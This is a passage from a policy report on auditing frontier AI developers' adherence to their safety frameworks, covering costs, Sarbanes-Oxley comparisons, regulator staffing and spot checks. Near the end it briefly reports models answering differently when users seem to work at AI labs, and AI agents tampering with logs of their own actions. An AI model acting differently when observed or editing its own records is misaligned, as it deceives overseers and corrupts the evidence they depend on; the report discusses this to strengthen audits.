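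Regulators can also ask for an assessment of whether the framework is adequate, alongside the adherence result. Suppose a framework would remove 60% of a risk if the company followed it exactly, but the company delivers only 70% of that protection, which removes 42% of the risk. The company then deletes every promise it was failing to keep. Its adherence rises to 100%, but it still removes only 42% of the risk. A regulator who saw only the adherence score would think the company had improved.

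Fully assessing whether a framework is adequate is difficult, but an assessor could identify and report weakened protections just by comparing the old and new versions. The regulator could then ask the company about deleted promises while it still had staff working to meet them.

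## What adherence assessments cost and who could carry them out

A developer pays a fee for an adherence audit, its staff spend time helping the auditor, and it may have to delay a release. The regulator also has to spend time reading the report and acting on it.

A yearly audit might cost $2 million. This is a guess, but it is consistent with Brundage and colleagues' estimate of $1 million or more for a level 2 audit, the least demanding kind that could check adherence properly. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the three state laws place their heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The audit would cost 0.4% of revenue for a company just above that threshold and 0.01% for one with revenue of $20 billion.

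The fee is therefore a weak objection to auditing large developers. But it is twice the maximum Illinois penalty for a first violation, so a company that cared only about money might skip its first audit and pay the fine. Few companies are likely to try this, because the maximum rises to $3 million for later violations and a missing report would be easy to notice.

### What public companies pay for a similar check

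The closest case with measured costs comes from accounting. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(a) requires the managers of every public company to assess each year whether its internal controls over financial reporting work. These controls are the procedures a company uses to prevent and catch errors and fraud in its accounts. Section 404(b) requires an independent auditor to test the controls as well and give an opinion on them, though many smaller and younger companies are exempt.

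Part (a) resembles the self-assessment in the EU's Code, and part (b) resembles the Illinois audit. The Illinois auditor must also assess internal controls, although DLA Piper notes that the act doesn't define that term.

In *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tracked the audit fees of 98 companies that lost their exemption from part (b). It also cited a 2023 survey of companies' internal costs by the consultancy Protiviti. Neither sample represents all public companies.

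| Cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Rise in audit fees in the year a company loses its exemption | $219,000, or 13% (median) |
| Further rise in the following year | $47,000 (median) |
| Internal compliance costs, revenue of $1 billion to $10 billion | $1 million to $1.3 million (average) |
| Internal compliance costs, revenue above $10 billion | About $1.8 million (average) |

A first AI audit would probably cost much more than $219,000, because the auditor would first have to learn the company's business. Public companies already pay someone to audit their accounts, so the auditor who tests their controls knows the business and only has to add to work already being done.

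An assessment would also cost a developer more than the assessor's fee. GAO's analysis of an older survey suggests that auditors' fees made up almost half of what companies subject to part (b) spent on Section 404. If the proportion were the same for AI developers, a $2 million fee would imply a total cost of about $4 million, or 0.8% of revenue for a developer at the threshold.

Small companies find the Sarbanes-Oxley audit hardest to afford. The chief executive of Arcutis, which develops treatments for skin diseases, told Congress that the company had spent $11 million on complying with the audit requirement, according to Thomson Reuters' *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens*. Its auditor's fees had roughly doubled. No developer covered by the Illinois audit is that small, but a developer that crosses the Illinois threshold after the audits begin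 has only 90 days to hire an auditor, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Sarbanes-Oxley exempts most growing companies from its audit for up to five years after they go public.

Costs can also grow when the rules stay the same. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that the company's auditor spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, while the fees rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms. The board's officials replied that the auditing standard hadn't changed since 2007 and that their approach to inspections had stayed consistent.

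Both accounts could be partly right, because auditors who expect an inspector to criticise thin paperwork will produce more paperwork. The Gujarat experiment suggests that AI regulators should re-check auditors' findings, but doing so may increase paperwork in the same way. Regulators could limit the increase by penalising auditors for wrong findings and not for short files.

### What the audits improved

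GAO cites a study of companies that had to correct unreliable accounts. Auditors had warned of bad controls at 34% of them, while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. The other 66% had received a favourable opinion, which the auditor revised only after the problem became public. Another study found that auditors had reported serious weaknesses in controls before 36 of 127 frauds, or 28%.

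An auditor who catches about a third of serious problems is useful but not reassuring. In the earlier invented group of 940 model releases that had passed a documentation review, 140 had a serious lapse. An auditor who caught 34% of those lapses would miss 92 of them, and 892 releases would pass the audit. The chance of a lapse after a clean audit would be about 10%, compared with 15% before the audit and 5% after a clean audit by the better auditor in the earlier example. Financial auditors reached a detection rate of about a third after two decades of practice, with agreed standards and a body that inspects their work.

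It is hard to tell from comparing audited and exempt companies whether the audits prevent errors. From 2014 to 2016, 2.7% of the smaller companies that needed the audit made a material correction to their accounts each year, compared with 2.5% of exempt companies, leaving out a group of mostly young companies whose rate was 4%. The audits could prevent errors and still leave the rates this close, because auditors also find errors that would otherwise have stayed hidden, which raises the number of corrections. The companies also differ in size and age.

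People at audited companies tend to think the audits help. In Protiviti's surveys from 2019 to 2021, most respondents named better internal controls as one of the main benefits. Several audit committee members told GAO that the audits made companies more disciplined. These are opinions, but they come from people whose companies would save money without the requirement.

Cunningham (2025), who criticised the act in testimony to the House of Representatives, argued that a company with strong controls can still misreport its finances, and one with weak controls can report them accurately. The same is true of safety. Anthropic could have had an excellent procedure for testing its bioweapon filters and still left the contractor platforms off the list of places to test. An AI auditor should therefore check whether a sample of the promises was kept, as well as testing the procedures for keeping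 them.

### Staff time and delay

Money may be the smaller cost, because a developer can't quickly hire more people who understand its most dangerous tests.

The burden an audit puts on a developer depends less on the total staff time it takes than on whose time it is and when the auditor needs it. Suppose a developer has 300 safety staff and an audit takes 600 working days of their time. That averages two days each, less than 1% of the year. But if 200 of those days fall on the ten people who run the biological and cyber evaluations, each of them loses about a month. If that is the month before a release, the audit could make the testing worse.

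Developers can't avoid this by handing over documents instead. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks giving an auditor a million documents is as useless as giving them none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he says in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. He is probably exaggerating, since an auditor can compare a test log with a release date without talking to anyone, but someone has to explain where the logs are and what is missing from them.

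A sensible auditor would read the records first, interview the staff who run the evaluations only after a release, and take routine questions to someone else. This might reduce the time those staff spend on the assessment from a month to a week.

Time and money saved on audits also might not go to safety. GAO reports that one biotechnology company expected its exemption to save about $1 million in 2020, which it planned to spend on research and development. An AI developer might likewise spend its savings on capabilities research.

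Delaying a release could cost more than everything else in an audit. If a new model would raise a company's $20 billion annual revenue by 5%, each week of delay would cost the company about $19 million, nearly ten times the audit fee. A yearly audit that isn't tied to releases, like the one in Illinois, need not delay them. Requiring every model to pass an audit before release would cost far more, but it could stop a dangerous model from being released. Lawmakers who want this requirement should probably limit it to a few promises that an auditor can check in days.

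### How many people regulators have

In July 2025 the chairs who drafted the safety chapter of the AI Office's Code endorsed a proposal to expand the office's AI safety unit, which has about 40 people, to 100. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, told the European Parliament in 2026 that the office employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in the safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a slightly lower figure for the unit in July 2026.

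Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance have 71 people between them, and that the Commission expects to add about 40 posts across the two in 2027. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) mentions an expansion by 38 people, which is probably the same recruitment. Even if every new post went to the safety unit, it would have only about 80 people.

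Others wanted more staff for the office than the chairs did. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 people in those two units alone. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

Forty people would allow about three to eight officials for each of the 5 to 15 developers that the chairs expected the rules to cover, which might be workable. But the same people also have to evaluate models, respond to incidents and advise companies on the rules. The chairs complained that staff constantly faced urgent deadlines, so nobody had the job of following the frontier of AI development.

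Recruitment is also slow. The chairs wanted the Commission to copy Britain's AI Security Institute, which pays technical staff unusually well for government and seeks candidates in California. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that at least two people had left the AI Office for the British institute that year.

The office still sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, less than a month after receiving its new powers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In some of them, it asked leading developers about security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. By November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and what they had changed as a result. It has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.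 It says it can interview a company's staff during investigations, which partly makes up for the chairs dropping the promise of interviews from the Code.

Sending developers questions takes far fewer people than checking their answers. Pour Demain and other groups argued in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rely on what developers say about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including evaluation results (summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

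It is less clear how many specialists the American states will have. California and Illinois gave much of the work to their emergency management agencies, which mostly deal with other kinds of disaster. According to Davis Polk, New York's law calls for a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Alston & Bird wrote in January 2026, before lawmakers finished amending the law, that the department would also make rules, charge fees and publish a yearly report on AI safety.

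Charging developers fees is a good way to pay for supervision. If ten developers each paid $500,000 a year, a state office could employ 25 people at a cost of $200,000 each. The fee would not be a heavy burden for a developer with $500 million in revenue, and the office would depend less on the state's yearly budget.

### What a short-staffed regulator should do

An agency with too few people could still ask for more reports, because reading them is not much work. If an official needed two days to read each of 15 audit reports and eight more to follow up on it, the total would be 150 days, less than one person's working year. A report that lists broken promises might save time, because officials would know which records to request. This assumes that auditors put the most serious findings first. Regulators should insist on that, because fifteen 400-page reports with the one important lapse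 in an appendix would be worse than useless.

Regulators could instead let auditors do the checking. This is more promising, but a state would still need public staff to know which auditors to believe. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board registers audit firms, writes their standards, inspects their work and disciplines them. Illinois has created no comparable body.

Audits could also make the shortage worse. Auditors, regulators and developers all want to hire the same few people, and private firms can usually pay more than governments. If a law required many audits at once, auditing firms might hire staff away from the agency that has to read the audit reports.

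Overseeing a few audit firms still takes less work than examining every developer directly. A small regulator would therefore probably benefit from audits if it kept a handful of capable staff to re-check some of the findings and bring cases. Without those staff, it would have little reason to collect the audit reports.

### Who could do the work

Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of reviewer. Specialist AI audit firms, such as BABL AI and Holistic AI, come closest to combining knowledge of frontier AI with experience of compliance reviews. But they mostly examine products that other companies build with AI, and their own security tends to be weak.

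Illinois requires auditors to have demonstrated expertise in frontier-model safety, so an accounting firm might not qualify on its own. A joint team is therefore the most likely result.

The White House accord has already created some demand for auditors, but the market is small. If 5 to 15 developers each paid $2 million a year, it would be worth $10 million to $30 million a year. Homewood and colleagues suspect the big accounting firms might find this too little to justify risking their reputations. An audit mandate will therefore attract some new auditors, but it probably won't create a large, competitive industry.

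Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. If he is right, hardly anyone could audit a frontier developer. His standard makes sense for judging whether a model is safe, but it is too demanding for most adherence checks, which need one person who understands the test and several who are good with records.

Keeping auditors independent is also difficult when so few people are qualified. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, says that seating auditors alongside a developer's employees is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo worries that auditors will make friends at staff drinks and find it hard to criticise the company. If no other firm can replace the auditing firm, it could at least change the people on its team every few years.

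### Whether auditors' methods keep up

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build model evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

Models may also behave differently for different people. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, reported giving models the same tasks while varying who they appeared to be talking to. When the user seemed to work at an AI lab, the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length. The effects were small on average. But Krywko reports that older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, while newer ones no longer do. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says the field doesn't really know how to solve this.

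An adherence auditor can avoid much of the problem, because a log of who approved a release doesn't change when the reader does.

Some of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face tampered with the records of their own actions. As developers give more of their work to AI agents, the agents will write more of the logs that auditors rely on, and an honest company could hand over false records without knowing it. Auditors should therefore find out early whether any model could have edited the evidence, and developers should keep a copy that no model can change.

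### One audit for several governments

Illinois, California, New York and the EU could each ask for an audit of the same company. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the Illinois act effectively covers every major frontier developer in the world, because it applies to any developer whose models people in the state can use. California's and New York's laws apply just as broadly, and EU law covers many of the same companies.

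If four parties each wanted their own audit at $2 million, a developer would pay $8 million a year, and the same ten evaluation experts would sit through four sets of interviews. One shared audit with three supplements at $200,000 each would cost $2.6 million. Sparing the experts repeated interviews is a better reason to share an audit than saving money, because the developer can't buy more of their time.

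Sharing assessments is realistic because the rules overlap heavily, and OpenAI already uses one framework for California and Europe. Levi and colleagues note that developers have until 2028 to work out how to combine their compliance in Illinois with their compliance in the other two states. Governments can help by agreeing on a common set of questions, such as whether the company ran its promised tests, kept its safeguards on and protected its model weights. Each government could then add questions about its own reporting deadlines.

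Developers could also reuse checks they already pay for. Anthropic holds an outside certificate for information security, and OpenAI has committed to outside audits of its security controls. An adherence auditor could test a sample of this work and then rely on it to check some security promises. Sarbanes-Oxley auditors similarly save effort by examining a company's accounts and controls together.

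A serious disadvantage of a shared audit is that one lenient auditor could mislead four governments at once. Separate audits would give each government a chance to notice what the others had missed. As a reasonable compromise, governments could share the evidence but reach their own verdicts. Each would receive the full report, including what the auditor couldn't check, and could send someone to re-examine a finding and share the result with the others.

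### Timing and spot checks

Developers don't need a full audit every year. An auditor could examine everything when a company first reaches a new risk tier or rewrites its framework, and do a shorter check in other years. This would put the most effort in when the danger is greatest. But a company can switch off a safeguard in those other years too, so the shorter checks should cover some promises that nobody has a particular reason to doubt.

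Suppose a framework contains 60 promises, and each year the auditor checks the five most important ones and 15 of the other 55, chosen at random. If a full audit costs $400,000 to set up and $1.6 million to check all 60 promises, the shorter audit would cost about $930,000, less than half as much.

If the company had broken six of the 55 lesser promises, the auditor would have about an 87% chance of finding at least one of them, but a 27% chance of finding any particular one. Spot checks are thus a good way to learn whether a company is generally careless, but they would probably miss a single lapse. The five promises that the auditor checks every year should be the ones that could contribute to a catastrophe if broken, such as keeping bioweapon filters on wherever outsiders can reach a model.

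Regulators with the power to demand records can do spot checks without an auditor. An official in Brussels could pick three promises from a developer's framework and ask for the original logs within two weeks. Checking 15 developers this way each year would take 45 requests, which a few people could handle. The official should choose the promises only after the period under review has ended, because a company that knew them in advance could keep those three and neglect the rest.
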